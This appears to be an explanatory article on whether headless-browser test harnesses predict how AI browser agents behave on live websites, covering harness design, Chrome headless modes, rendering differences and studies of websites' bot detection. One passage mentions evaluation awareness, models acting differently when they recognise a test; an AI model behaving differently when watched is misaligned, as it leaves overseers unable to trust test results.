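# Does an AI agent's behavior in a headless browser test predict its behavior in a real browser?

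## What is a headless test harness, and what would it have to predict?

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and uses software tools to click, type and scroll on them. Companies sell browser agents to the public for chores such as filling in forms, comparing products and booking travel. Developers and researchers mostly test them in a test harness, which is software that starts a browser, gives the agent a task, passes its actions to the browser and scores the result. The browser is often headless, meaning that it loads and runs pages without opening a window. The test often uses a copy of a website and a fictional customer. After release, the agent works in ordinary browsers on live websites, with people's own accounts and money. The predictive validity of the test results is how well they predict the agent's behavior under those conditions.

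### One booking, step by step

For *FP-Agent*, a study of how to tell browser agents from people, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a flight-booking website with short text fields, date pickers, drop-down menus and toggles. All seven agents they tried completed the booking, typically within three minutes, though the open-source agent Skyvern sometimes took ten.

One example is BrowserGym, an open-source harness that runs the Chromium browser through Playwright, software that lets a program control a browser. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), the harness begins a run by logging in, creating any records the task needs, opening the starting page and giving the agent its goal. Here, the goal might be a morning flight from Toronto to Lisbon on March 12 with one carry-on bag.

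Next the harness collects the page's structure and a screenshot. The structure consists of the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code, and the accessibility tree, a related description of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers also use. BrowserGym gives every element an identifying number and records its position on the screen and how much of it is visible. It also lists the open tabs and any error message from the previous action.

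The model receives only part of this. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and a raw DOM 1,000,000, so their tools shorten the input, for instance by cutting text from the bottom of the page. That could remove a baggage rule in the small print there. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark that tests web agents against an adaptive attacker, the model receives the task, the page's address, its own previous action, the accessibility tree and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. Other agents receive only the page's structure or only screenshots.

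The model answers with an action, say a click on element 169, the departure field. BrowserGym translates the action into Playwright code and runs it. If a menu covers the field, Playwright raises an error, and the error text goes into the model's next input so the agent can correct itself. Then the harness reads the page again, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit, which is 30 steps on several of the benchmarks that BrowserGym supports. The agent can take only the actions the harness permits. *ANGLER* allows ten types of action, which do not include opening a tab or leaving the website, so an agent that would normally check a rival airline or look up a loyalty number in its user's email cannot do so there.

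The last step is to score the run. On a website that the testers host, a short program can search the site's database for a booking with the right date and passenger. An airline will not open its database to researchers, so tests on live sites need another method, and many use a second model as judge. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a project that trains web agents, gives its judge the instruction, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a history of the actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if the judge approves and the agent's responses followed the required format. A database check would catch a booking for the wrong day regardless of the agent's final answer, while a judge has to detect the mistake from the screenshots or the history. After a run on copied sites such as those of WebArena, a widely used benchmark, BrowserGym restores the servers to their starting state, but a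 real airline account has no such reset.

### Headless and headed browsers

*Chrome Headless mode*, by Kvitek in Google's documentation for the Chrome browser, describes headless operation as running "in an unattended environment, without any visible UI". The browser still fetches the page and runs its scripts, and it can produce a screenshot, because drawing a page does not require a monitor. A headed browser (Kvitek writes "headful") does the same work with a window on the screen.

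The words therefore describe the browser's window, not who controls the browser. Puppeteer, another automation framework, starts Chrome headless by default, and changing one setting makes the same script drive a visible browser. Playwright can also run in either mode, but according to Playwright's *Browsers*, it ships a regular Chromium build for headed mode and a separate one for headless mode. Switching modes therefore changes the program as well as the window by default.

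People often use "headless test" to mean all of the automation, copied websites and invented accounts together. This loose usage causes trouble when someone tries to make a test more realistic, because showing the browser window doesn't change the copied airline website, the invented passenger or the automation framework. Conversely, an agent doing paid work for a customer may use a headless browser. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) note in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* that browsing agents run with or without a visible window, depending on the constraints of the job.

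### Where deployed agents run

The term "real browser" also covers more than one condition. Some agents work through an extension in the browser that a person already uses. In October 2026 OpenAI let its ChatGPT extension for Chrome click, type and submit in the user's open tabs. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that the user is typically already signed in there. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude in Chrome, also works with the accounts that the user has open.

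Other agents are built into their own browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. OpenAI set August 9, 2026 as Atlas's last day and moved its functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The desktop app's built-in browser keeps its own state and does not touch the user's Chrome profile, according to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It therefore runs on the user's computer, but without the cookies, signed-in sessions and extensions of their usual browser.

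In a third arrangement, the browser runs on the provider's machines. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote computer with its own sessions, separate from any account signed in on the user's device. The agent keeps working after the user closes the laptop and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

A website can detect some features of the machine a browser runs on. Wang and colleagues recorded these for each of their seven agents. For agents on a local computer, the values mostly reflected the host. Claude's extension and the open-source agent Browser Use both reported a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels on the researchers' MacBook and 1536 by 864 on their Windows laptop. Manus, an agent that runs in the cloud, did about 97 percent of its tasks on a Linux system and consistently reported 4 gigabytes of memory, six processor cores and no installed fonts,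 which looks more like a test server than a home computer. For a hosted agent, a harness on a rented Linux machine may be closer to ordinary use than a test on the researcher's own desktop.

Results from one setup may not hold for another. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) examined how ready online merchants are for AI customers. They treated three kinds of visitor separately: a bot that identifies itself, a headless browser that identifies itself, and an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operates while a person approves each step. They warn that results "do not transfer between profiles".

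### What can differ between test and use

The browser is one of eight layers at which a test can depart from use.

| Layer | Common in a harness | Common in use |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Headless Chromium under an automation framework | The user's Chrome, a browser with a built-in agent, or a remote browser |
| Network address | Data center or university | Home, office or the provider's data center |
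| Website | Simulated site that resets after a run | Live site that changes without notice |
| Account and history | Invented account, empty browser profile | Signed-in accounts, cookies, saved passwords |
| Task | One fixed instruction with a checkable result | Vague requests that change midway |
| Human supervision | None | A person who can answer, approve or interrupt |
| Scoring | Database check or judge model | The user's own verdict, perhaps weeks later |
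| The model's beliefs | The model may take the session for a test | The model may take the session for real work |

Testers can change one layer and leave the rest alone. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, still uses Chromium under Playwright but keeps saved passwords, cookies and browsing history from one trial to the next, to imitate a workstation that somebody has used for years. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, keeps the sites simulated but adds the pop-ups, cookie-consent dialogs and network delays that cleaner copies leave out.

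Moving to live sites changes the website layer completely. The added realism improves ecological validity, the resemblance between test conditions and everyday ones, but it also introduces variation that nobody controls, as *StressWeb* (2026) notes. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a study of testing on live sites, lists geographic location, the time of the run and passing changes on the server among the things that disturb comparisons between runs. Failures also become harder to interpret because, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues observe, a single result mixes the agent's own shortcomings with the site's refusals or omissions. If the agent reports that no flight costs less than $200, it may have misread the page, or the site may have quoted fares for another country because of the network address or withheld them from an automated visitor. A single figure for the "gap" between test and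 use combines these causes, although each needs a different fix.

An agent's results can be better or worse depending on whether a person supervises it. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every web-agent benchmark in the literature was non-interactive, with no user to answer the agent's questions. In such a test, an agent that stops to ask which of two airports the customer prefers looks like a failure, though in real use the question might lead to the right booking. A person watching can also catch a wrong date before paying, which makes the outcome better than the agent would have achieved alone. Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and a model that does so may act differently from one that believes the customer is real.

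*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues for studying AI agents with the methods of behavioral science, and concludes that evaluations should test the agent in its environment rather than the model alone. On that view, a harness score describes a particular combination of layers, and applying it to another combination is a prediction that can turn out wrong.

### Four things a test might predict

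Whether a headless test predicts real-browser behavior well enough depends on what it is used for. One use may require the absolute rate of a behavior, such as the share of bookings that succeed. A customer choosing between products may need only their ranking. A developer may care most about the kinds of failure, and a safety team about the worst case.

A harness could predict which of two agents does better on the live site without predicting how often either succeeds. In an invented example, both agents attempt the flight booking many times in a harness. On the live site, 35 percent of attempts fail for a reason unrelated to the agent's skill, such as a login that expires before payment.

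| | Success in the harness | Success in use, if the obstacle affects both agents | Success in use, if it affects only Agent A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Agent B | 60% | 39% | 60% |

When the obstacle affects both agents, each keeps 65 percent of its successes. The harness still ranks them correctly, so a customer who picked Agent A because of the test made the right choice, but it overstates both success rates. Agent A fails on 48 percent of real bookings instead of 20 percent, so a company that planned its customer support around the test would get more than twice as many complaints as it expected. If the obstacle affects only Agent A, perhaps because the airline blocks the addresses its provider uses, the ranking is wrong too.

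The ranking of agents is therefore easier to predict than their absolute scores, but it holds only if the change of conditions affects the agents roughly equally. Cherep and colleagues cite a result from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. Both the absolute performance and the ranking of standard algorithms changed between two seemingly equivalent versions of one task. This shows that rankings can change, but because those algorithms were not browser agents, it is little evidence of how often this happens on the web.

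Success rates can also agree while the failures differ. According to Cherep and colleagues, a score does not identify a property of behavior if two agents get the same score but differ in that property. Suppose two agents each complete 80 percent of bookings. One leaves the remaining trips unbooked and tells the customer, while the other buys tickets for the wrong day. Only a record of the actions, or a score that counts wrong purchases separately, would distinguish them. A harness may predict the kinds of failure well even when its success rates are off, since an agent that confuses day and month in a copied date picker will probably do so in the original.

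The worst case is the hardest to forecast, partly because it is rare. Suppose an agent makes a ruinous purchase once in 1,000 bookings. The chance that 100 independent test runs contain no such purchase is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent, yet 100,000 real bookings would produce about 100 of them. If *n* runs are all clean, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, which is 3 percent for 100 runs. This limit holds only if the test cases come from the same conditions as real use. If the harness has no saved credit card or hostile pages, its runs don't cover bookings that involve them. Testers can search for bad cases deliberately, as *ANGLER* does with its attacker. A search may find a failure that thousands of ordinary runs would miss, but it doesn't estimate how often customers will encounter that failure.

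## Does a headless browser show the agent the same page?

A headless browser receives the same page code as a headed one, unless the website detects headless mode and responds differently. It may still draw the page differently, and how much depends first on which headless browser the harness starts. Chrome has had two, and Playwright, the framework that BrowserGym uses, still starts the older one by default.

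### Old and new headless Chrome

Google added headless mode to Chrome in 2017, with version 59. People started it from the ordinary Chrome program, but Kvitek explains that it was a separate browser that shared none of the code specific to Chrome. It did use Blink, Chrome's page-layout engine, according to the notes on headless mode from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It lacked the rest of the browser, such as support for extensions, except for parts its developers had written again separately. It also had its own bugs. An automated test could pass with a visible window and fail in headless mode, or the other way round, according to Chrome's 2023 documentation.

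Chrome 112 introduced a new headless mode in early 2023. It is ordinary Chrome with all its functions, except that it doesn't display the windows it creates. Later that year, Google released the old mode as a separate program called chrome-headless-shell. *Removing --headless=old from Chrome* (Kvitek, 2024) announced that version 132 would drop the old mode from Chrome itself. Since that version, Chrome's headless option has started the new mode, and anyone who wants the old one has to download the shell.

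By default, Playwright uses this shell, a separate build, for headless mode. For headed mode, it has used Chrome for Testing, a Chrome build for automated tests, since version 1.57, according to Playwright's *Release notes*. The notes list no later change to these defaults through version 1.65, the current version in December 2026. A tester can get the new headless mode by choosing the "chromium" channel in the settings or by pointing Playwright to an installed copy of Chrome or Edge.

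Puppeteer, by contrast, has started the new mode by default since version 22 and offers the shell as a faster option that doesn't completely match regular Chrome, according to its *Headless mode* page. Selenium passes the headless option to Chrome, so it also gets the new mode. The setting "headless: true" therefore starts the old implementation in Playwright and ordinary Chrome in Puppeteer, and a paper that mentions only "headless Chromium" doesn't identify which one the agent used.

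When Playwright's developers made the headless shell the default, they noted that it differs from the headed build in some edge cases but that most testing scenarios are unaffected. That is probably right for conventional software tests, in which a script finds a button by its label and checks what happens after a click. Slightly different letter shapes don't affect such a script, but they might affect a model that works from screenshots.

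### Differences from the mode, the machine and the framework

Developers often switch a test to headless mode when they move it from a laptop to a bare Linux server. They can then easily blame headless mode for differences caused by the server, or by settings that the automation framework applies in either mode.

Whether the browser is headless only partly determines how it draws graphics. According to the list of options in Chromium's source code, the headless shell uses SwiftShader by default, a program that draws graphics on the main processor instead of a graphics card, to keep results consistent between machines. A tester can switch this off, but hardware drawing still requires a suitable machine. On a server without a graphics card, a headed browser would probably draw in software too. Pages with heavy graphics, such as interactive maps, are the most likely to suffer.

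Font rendering depends on both the headless shell and the machine. The shell has its own default for hinting, the adjustment of letter shapes to the pixel grid, which also affects whether letters can start at a fraction of a pixel. The installed fonts vary by machine, and operating systems draw the same font differently. Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing*, a guide to tests that compare screenshots, calls font rendering "the big one" among the reasons screenshots differ, ahead of graphics drivers and headless mode.

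In a 2022 bug report preserved in Lightrun's *Chromium and webkit headless/head rendering differences*, a user took screenshots of a pie chart on one Linux system in headless mode and in headed mode, which shows a browser window. Repeated screenshots in the same mode were identical, but the two modes produced different screenshots in Chromium and in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. Some of the differing pixels were in the chart itself, not in the text. Firefox showed no difference. A Playwright maintainer traced the mismatches to fonts, antialiasing (the smoothing of edges) and scrollbars, which headless mode hid and headed mode might show. A visible scrollbar can narrow the page by several pixels, enough to push the last word of a line onto the next. The report predates new headless mode, so it describes the older browser that Playwright still starts by default.

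The framework usually sets the window size. Chromium's headless mode uses a virtual screen, which is 800 by 600 pixels by default according to *Headless --screen-info switch*. Kvitek's *Screen configuration for automation and testing with Chrome Headless* says this screen is independent of any physical display, so running the test on a laptop with a large monitor doesn't change its size. Playwright then sets its own viewport, the visible area of the page, to 1280 by 720 pixels unless the tester chooses otherwise, whether the browser is headless or has a visible window.

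A Playwright update can also change the layout. According to Releasebot's *Playwright Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Playwright's device presets began passing their screen size to the page in version 1.64, released on October 7, 2026. A website that chooses its layout by screen size may therefore appear with a different layout in the same test after the update.

Other defaults also stay the same whether or not the window is visible. Playwright's *BrowserType* lists a light color scheme, animations on, and no permission for pages to use things like the user's location. A person who prefers dark pages and has let an airline's site see their location gets a different page. Language and time zone come from the machine unless the tester sets them. That can matter for the flight on March 12, because a site may write the date as 3/12 for an American browser and 12/3 for a Portuguese one.

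Extensions and the clipboard do depend on the mode. The old headless browser, which Playwright uses by default, couldn't run tests that needed an installed extension, so it can't reproduce a session in which a password manager fills in the login or an ad blocker removes a banner. The new headless mode can reproduce such a session. Since version 1.62, Playwright has also kept the clipboard in headless mode separate from the operating system's, so an agent can't paste a booking reference that its user copied from an email program.

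Headless mode by itself doesn't speed up time. Chrome has an option, off by default, that fast-forwards a page's timers, and Kvitek uses it to bring a counter that ticks once a second to 42 without the wait. The shell also has an experimental option that lets the controlling program decide when the browser draws each frame. In ordinary runs, timing depends more on the machine's speed and how long the harness waits. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark that scores web agents' individual steps, enforces a short pause after each action so that the page can finish loading before the next screenshot, since without it an agent may see a half-open menu.

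Testing in somebody's everyday browser doesn't remove all of these differences. When Playwright attaches to a browser that is already running, it applies its own settings for color scheme, animation, downloads and window focus by default, though testers can turn these off since version 1.60. Playwright also doesn't support automating Chrome's default user profile, which holds the person's history and saved logins, and its documentation recommends using a separate profile.

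### How a difference reaches the agent

Whether a difference between the headless and real page matters depends on what the model receives. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of screenshot-based agents on live websites, distinguishes vision-based agents, which click at pixel coordinates, from DOM-based agents, which pick from a numbered list of page elements.

Suppose the server lacks the airline's font and substitutes a wider one. The fare rules on the payment page now take six lines instead of five, which moves the "Pay" button down by 24 pixels. The button is still element 212 with the label "Pay", so an agent that clicks by element number behaves as before. A vision-based agent needs new coordinates, but it can read them from the new screenshot, so the shift alone should rarely cause a failure. The shift becomes a problem if it pushes the button below the visible part of the page, or if the font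 finishes loading after the screenshot and the button moves before the click.

Pixel density can cause a subtler error. On many laptops the browser uses two physical pixels for each unit of page width, a scale factor of 2, so a page 1,440 units wide gives a screenshot 2,880 pixels wide. If the model picks a button at (1000, 600) in that screenshot, the software has to divide by two and click at (500, 300) on the page. Playwright's default scale factor is 1, so the two sets of coordinates are the same. If the agent's software doesn't divide, a test at that default won't expose the bug, but on a customer's laptop with a scale factor of 2 the agent would miss its targets even when the model had chosen the right button.

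A narrower window can also change the page structure. Many websites replace their row of links with a menu button when the window is too narrow to fit it. Suppose the airline's site does this below 1,100 pixels, and the agent has to add a bag to an existing booking.

| | Window 1,280 pixels wide | Window 1,024 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | Links: Book, Check in, Manage booking | An icon with three lines |
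| Accessibility tree | Three links | One button, "Menu" |
| Actions to reach the booking | Click "Manage booking" | Click the icon, wait for the menu, click "Manage booking" |

In the narrow window, a vision-based agent has to know what the menu icon means. An agent that reads the accessibility tree has to infer that "Menu" leads to bookings, because the tree normally leaves out hidden links. The raw DOM may still contain the link, but if the agent tries to click it, Playwright waits for it to become visible and eventually reports an error. Opening the menu also takes at least one more action each time, and the limit is often 30. If the agent handles the menu correctly 95 percent of the time and must use it four times, the menu alone reduces the chance of success to 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81 percent.

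These widths are realistic. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), a benchmark built by altering websites in controlled ways, gives each vision-based model the window size its provider recommends. For Claude, that is 1024 by 768, which is narrower than Playwright's default and would make the airline's site show the menu button.

### Display settings of deployed agents

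Deployed agents don't share a standard display either. Wang and colleagues also recorded color and text settings for their seven agents, shown in the table beside the screen sizes. HDR (high dynamic range) is a wider range of brightness, and P3 is a wider range of colors than the older sRGB standard.

| Agent | Reported screen | Other display settings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Claude's extension and Browser Use, on a MacBook | 1440 × 900 | HDR, P3 colors |
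| Comet, on the same MacBook | 1440 × 900 | HDR, P3 colors, apparently enlarged text |
| Skyvern, on the same MacBook | 1920 × 1080 | No HDR, sRGB colors |
| ChatGPT Agent, in the cloud | 1280 × 960 | No HDR, one font (Calibri), apparently enlarged text |
| Manus, in the cloud | 1280 × 1100 | No HDR, no installed fonts |

Wang and colleagues measured how many pixels a sample of text occupied and inferred from unusually large values that ChatGPT Agent, and Comet on the Mac, enlarged the text. They suggested that larger text might make pages easier to read. Comet's values on Windows were normal, so the same product may lay out a page differently on two computers. Skyvern reported a screen size that wasn't the MacBook's. It reported the same size on Linux, along with a New York time zone on a machine set to Los Angeles, which suggests that its software sets these values in advance.

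The browser window can also be smaller than the screen, such as when a user keeps a narrow window beside a document. The 56 students who did the same tasks on their own computers produced 57 different combinations of browser settings, so a headed test on one laptop covers a small part of this variety.

### Experiments on resolution, layout and input

Several studies have measured how much such settings matter, with mixed results. *OpenApps* (2025), a set of simulated apps whose appearance researchers can vary, tested the vision-based agent UI-TARS at 480 by 320, 1280 by 720 and 1920 by 1080 pixels. The agent succeeded more often at higher resolutions in many versions of the apps, but with a dark theme, the high resolution significantly reduced its success. Playwright uses a light theme by default, so a tester who kept that setting would miss the drop.

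*UI-CUBE* (2025), which tests agents on business software, ran every task at 1024 by 768, 1920 by 1080 and 4K. At higher resolutions, agents made more grounding errors, choosing the right element but misjudging its position. They could also see more elements at once, which saved some exploratory steps, but their overall performance fell. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that trains open-source agents, found that input above 1920 by 1080 did not improve performance and sometimes slightly reduced it.

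All three results are compatible with a limit around 1920 by 1080, above which more pixels don't help. Below that limit, *OpenApps* mostly found gains from higher resolution, while *UI-CUBE* found losses. The conflict may come from the tasks or the agents, but "resolution" also covers two separate changes. A larger window shows more of the page and may change its layout, while a sharper image of the same window does not change the layout. Testers have to vary window size and sharpness separately to learn why a score changed.

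*How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) altered five real websites in 48 ways and tested four agents. Background color, the size and position of items, and the clarity of the cards that displayed them strongly influenced what the agents did. Font styling, text color and image sharpness had little effect. This suggests that small differences in how headless browsers draw letters probably matter little, though the study changed the design of the pages and not the browser. A font difference could still matter if it moves an item to another position.

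The input format also affects which mistakes an agent can make. *DeepShop* (2025), a benchmark of shopping tasks on live sites, found that an agent working from a page's HTML often missed product colors and the page's layout. Two agents that relied on screenshots with marked elements struggled to filter products by rating because the marking software misclassified buttons and skipped areas such as customer reviews. A rendering difference could disrupt the marked screenshots without affecting the HTML agent.

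Benchmarks differ in what they show the agent. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* gives all its agents the same 1440 by 900 pixel window, but Claude also receives a list of the page's interactive elements, while the others work from screenshots alone. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* gives its vision-based agents only screenshots, taken in windows of different sizes. Its text-based agents also receive the page address and the error from the last action, but its vision-based agents do not. A model's lead in either benchmark may partly reflect what the harness showed it.

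The resolution results may already be dated. *WebFovea* cites leaderboard figures from WebRetriever, a benchmark on live websites, in which Anthropic's computer-use agent succeeded on 16 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. Agents that improve this much may also make fewer of the position errors that *UI-CUBE* found in 2025.

No published study appears to have changed headless mode alone and measured the effect on a current AI agent. The pie-chart comparison comes closest, but it used an old browser and didn't test an agent. New headless mode runs the same program as headed Chrome, so its effect is probably small if the window, fonts and machine are the same. The shell could have a larger effect, especially on agents that work from screenshots.

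Showing that the effect is small would take many runs. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), a tester would need roughly 300 independent runs in each mode to detect a drop in success from 80 to 70 percent, and about 6,500 to detect a drop from 80 to 78 percent.

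## Do websites treat automated browsers differently?

Many popular websites block automated browsers, and they block headless Chromium most often. In early 2026, about 15 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked it from their homepage, and roughly half of those sites served the same page to Chromium with a visible window. Sites block browsers mostly because of bot detection, the methods used to identify whether a visitor is a program and choose a response. A site may also ask the visitor to solve a puzzle, or send a different page. Simulated sites usually do none of this, so the problem arises when a harness visits live sites, or when someone uses a score from simulated sites to predict an agent's success on live ones.

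### What a website can observe

When an agent opens the airline's homepage to book the flight to Lisbon, the server first receives the network address of the request. The address suggests a rented server if it belongs to a hosting company, or a person if it belongs to a home internet provider. The browser and the server then set up encryption through an exchange called the TLS handshake, in which the browser lists the encryption methods it supports. This list varies between programs, so the server can check whether it fits the browser that the visitor claims to use.

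A browser identifies itself in the request headers, short lines of text sent with every request for a page. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) reports that under Playwright's default settings, headless Chromium identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome". A site can therefore block these browsers just by checking the headers for that name.

Once a page loads, its scripts can read navigator.webdriver, a property that indicates whether a program controls the browser. It is true in every browser that Playwright runs, headless or headed. Scripts can also read the screen size, fonts and other settings that differ among deployed agents, and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

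| Signal | When the site gets it | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | First connection | Where the browser runs |
| TLS handshake | First connection | The browser program |
| Request headers | Every request | The browser, its mode and the framework's settings |
| Properties visible to scripts | After the page loads | The framework and the machine |
| Typing, scrolling, pointer | During the visit | The agent's own software |

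In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared six agents with human visitors and with conventional crawlers, which collect pages without a language model. They ran their own website and combined data on visitors' request timing, handshakes, headers and behavior. Claude's and Gemini's agents looked almost identical at the network level but differed in their pointer movements and key presses. One test page had a button that appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel. A person has to find the button with the mouse, but an agent may find it by reading the page's code.

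Using all the signals, a simple classifier (a program that sorts visits into types) identified every type of visitor correctly. After only three requests, which reveal little behavior, it scored above 60 percent. The test covered one website and only types the classifier had been trained on, which is much easier than recognizing an unfamiliar agent on the open web.

### 10,000 homepages in four browsers

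A site can collect these signals without acting on them, so Gundelach and colleagues measured how often sites refused automated browsers. They took the first 10,000 sites on Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, and opened each homepage in Chromium and Firefox, with and without a window. Playwright controlled all four setups with its default settings.

The researchers made the 40,000 visits from rented servers in Nuremberg between February 27 and March 2, 2026. They made the four visits to each site from the same IP address, in random order and within a short time, so a bad reputation for that address could not explain differences between the browsers. They counted a visit as blocked when the site returned an error code meaning "forbidden", "too many requests" or "service unavailable".

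| Browser | Page loaded | Site blocked the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 55.5% | 15.2% |
| Chromium, headed | 64.4% | 7.2% |
| Firefox, headless | 64.6% | 6.8% |
| Firefox, headed | 64.6% | 6.8% |

Most of the remaining visits failed for technical reasons, such as domain names that led to no website. Excluding all of those visits, about 22 percent of sites blocked headless Chromium and about 10 percent blocked headed Chromium.

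Of the 6,936 sites that answered both Chromium browsers, 772 blocked only the headless one and 14 blocked only the headed one. Of the 7,063 sites that answered both Firefox browsers, 15 blocked only the headless one and 12 only the headed one. Headless Firefox was blocked hardly more often than headed Firefox, so running without a window is not enough to provoke a block. Random blocking would affect headed and headless Chromium about equally, so the 14 sites also give a rough idea of the noise.

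To find the cause, on March 3 the researchers revisited 798 sites that had returned "forbidden" only to headless Chromium, this time with the headless browser sending the same headers as the headed one. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75 percent) now served the page. The paper reports no second visit with the original headers, so some sites may have changed their response anyway, but the low noise in the paired results suggests that few did. For most of these sites, then, the browser's name in the headers was enough to cause the block. The other 194 still blocked the headless browser, so they probably used checks beyond the headers, such as the handshake or page scripts.

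This finding concerns the browser's label, not an agent's ability to use a website. The headless and headed versions of Chromium were also different programs, which is Playwright's default.

Across all four browsers, 1,554 sites blocked at least one visit. Gundelach and colleagues attribute the blocking at 82 percent of these sites to bot detection, either because the error page came from a known vendor (59 percent) or because the site blocked some browsers and not others (23 percent). The remaining 18 percent blocked every browser that got a response. Some of these may be misconfigured servers, but others may refuse visitors from Germany or from data centers. A harness on a rented server would also fail to reach those sites, though an agent on a customer's home connection might reach them.

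Many sites collect evidence of automation that they do not yet use to block browsers. Of the 7,944 sites whose scripts the researchers could observe, 34 percent checked navigator.webdriver, and 46 percent checked at least one property that is useful only for detecting automation. Site operators could start acting on those checks at any time. Many more sites could then block headed tests, because Playwright sets navigator.webdriver in headed browsers too.

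The study is limited as evidence about browser agents because no AI model controlled the browsers, which only opened a page, waited and left. All visits came from data-center addresses, which probably raised the block rates for all four browsers. The study also didn't include people browsing by hand, so the results don't show how many of these sites would have blocked an ordinary visitor.

The researchers opened only homepages, and checks may be more common on other pages. They cite an earlier study by Krumnow and colleagues in which 14 percent of front pages detected a popular research browser, and 19 percent did when subpages were included. A site can also run its checks only at the most sensitive step. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a bot-detection tool called Precursor that evaluates behavior throughout a visit, and gives the example of a shop that leaves most pages open but requires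 a check at checkout. On such a site, an agent could search for flights without trouble and face its first check when it tries to pay.

Finally, the study counted a page as loaded whenever the server reported success, even if the site sent a page with fewer fares or an empty list of results.

### Agents that pass the first checks

Agents in ordinary browsers avoid many of the signals that lead websites to block headless tests. Suppose a developer tests an agent on an airline's site in headless Chromium on a rented server, while a customer uses the same model on that site through a Chrome extension at home. The developer gets an error because the browser sends headers that identify it as headless and connects from a data center, while the customer gets the page because the browser sends normal Chrome headers from a home IP address.

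Once the agent starts filling in the form, however, it may be easy to recognize. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and a total of 546 from 56 students, on three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. For all seven agents, the pointer jumped straight to the target, while the students' pointers traced curves across the page. The agents also scrolled in jumps.

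The agents' typing differed from people's and from one another's. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields. Claude's extension normally changed the field's value without key presses. When the researchers told it to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. Skyvern inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters. Browser Use pressed each key for about 10 milliseconds on average, with 5 milliseconds between keys, so it would enter "Lisbon" in about a tenth of a second. The students typed much more slowly and far less regularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

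Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80 percent of the sessions to tell the eight groups apart (the seven agents and the students), and tested it on the rest. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's sessions that the classifier finds and the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. A perfect score is 1. They also trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

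| Signals used | F1, same tasks | Lowest F1, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser settings only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behavior only | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Browser settings alone were the least accurate because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's extension often looked identical on the same computer. Behavior distinguished them almost perfectly, but was much less accurate on a new kind of task, especially flight booking. Adding browser settings restored most of the accuracy. This may overstate how well the method works, because the agents ran on a few machines and the students used their own, so the classifier could partly learn to recognize computers. On a website with millions of visitors, many people's settings would match an agent's.

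When the classifier used both kinds of signal, its accuracy leveled off after about one minute of activity, so an airline with a similar system could often identify an agent before it reached the payment page.

Existing commercial tools did much less. Wang and colleagues turned on the free AI-bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, and sent all seven agents to their site again. Only Manus was fully blocked, and the other six finished their tasks. Cloudflare stopped some background requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the browsers on the researchers' computers kept working. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identified itself. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid detection, which may catch more.

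A site that blocks an agent in a headless test may not block a customer's agent. A successful visit from an ordinary browser also doesn't show that the site took the agent for a person. An agent's typing patterns come mainly from its software, so a headless test can reproduce them even on a simulated site, but simulated sites normally have no detection system to respond to them.

### Different pages at the same address

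A website that doesn't block an automated browser may still send it different content from what it sends an ordinary browser. Most of the evidence comes from web privacy research, which uses automated browsers to count advertisements and tracking scripts on thousands of sites.

For *Towards Realistic and Reproducible Web Crawl Measurements* (2021), Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues visited 25,000 popular sites three times in spring 2020. On each visit, six browsers opened the same homepage at almost the same time, two from a cloud provider's address, two from a university's and two from a home connection. One browser in each pair was headless Chromium under Puppeteer with its standard settings. The other had a window and a plugin that hid common signs of automation.

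Few sites refused one kind of visitor every time. The researchers found 69 that never loaded in the headless browser but always loaded in the disguised one, 72 that rejected only the cloud address, and 30 that rejected only the disguised browser. They suspect that those 30 limited repeated requests, and that the disguised browser often arrived just after the headless one from the same address.

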